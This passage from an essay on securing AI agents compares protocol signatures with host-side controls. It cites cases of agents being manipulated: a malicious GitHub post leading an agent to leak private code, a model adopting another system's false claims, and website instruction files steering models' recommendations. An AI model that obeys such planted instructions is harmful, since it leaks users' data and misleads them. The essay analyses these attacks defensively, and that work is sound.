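Companies that can require safety features may prefer to require only the ones that benefit them. Cloudflare added signatures to its verified-bot programme on the same day that it began testing a way for sites to charge crawlers. Charging a crawler requires knowing which one is making the request, as Rijo notes. Signed commitments would be less attractive to an agent's operator, since they could be used as evidence against it.

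Specifications now change within months. MCP went through five versions in 20 months, while SNMP took more than 14 years to get a full standard with strong security. This faster pace is the best reason to doubt the later deadlines above. But MCP's fast revisions also retired features, and many servers still ran old versions long after the protocol had improved.

Other differences make the outlook worse. An agent with valid credentials can still misunderstand its instructions or follow someone else's. TechInformed describes how the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated that a malicious public post on GitHub could lead an agent to copy private code into a public page. Web Bot Auth would have identified the agent correctly but would not have prevented the leak.

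Liu tested a related weakness in one advanced model. Without tools for checking facts, the model adopted another system's false claim in 54 percent of trials when the claim came first. With full checking, it did so in 4 percent. A signature on the false claim would not have made it true. Liu calls the results exploratory because one of the experiment's planned controls failed.

Harm can also spread faster than it did when people sent the messages. The Drift thefts took only days, while DMARC took years to be widely adopted. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) warns that agents act in parallel and around the clock. If repairs come as slowly as the earlier ones did, they could be too late to prevent much of the damage, although a serious incident might persuade companies to act sooner, as Firesheep helped persuade them to adopt HTTPS.

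### Safety in the model or the host

Many engineers would put most of the protection in the host rather than the protocol. The host has access to both Okafor's instructions and the agent's next action. If she has set a limit of $5,000, ordinary code in the host can block a $12,000 order before it leaves Northfield. The supplier doesn't have to adopt anything, which avoids the adoption problem that stopped many earlier repairs.

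Companies are already building such controls. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that controls agents while they run and can add monitoring in hardware. According to TechInformed, Google Cloud's MCP servers include detailed permissions, audit logs and a filter against prompt injection. Xiong and colleagues consider MCP easiest to justify for serious business use when the host has its own explicit controls.

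Safety could also come from the model, if training taught it to ignore hidden instructions, but Chen and colleagues found reasons for caution. Some websites publish files with directions for AI systems on how to describe the site or which of its products to recommend. Including these directions made six openly available models more likely to give the requested description or recommendation, even after a warning to treat text from websites as untrusted. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models.

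"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" probably supports much of the case for host controls. They are likely to prevent more mistakes, and sooner, than any of the six features would in a shared protocol.

They do much less for the supplier, which can't inspect Northfield's host and may not know whether it has any limits. If a 40-pump order gets through, Northfield's logs will contain only what its own software wrote. A supplier that wants to prove who approved the order, or a buyer that wants to prove what the supplier promised, still needs a signed message that both companies' software can check.
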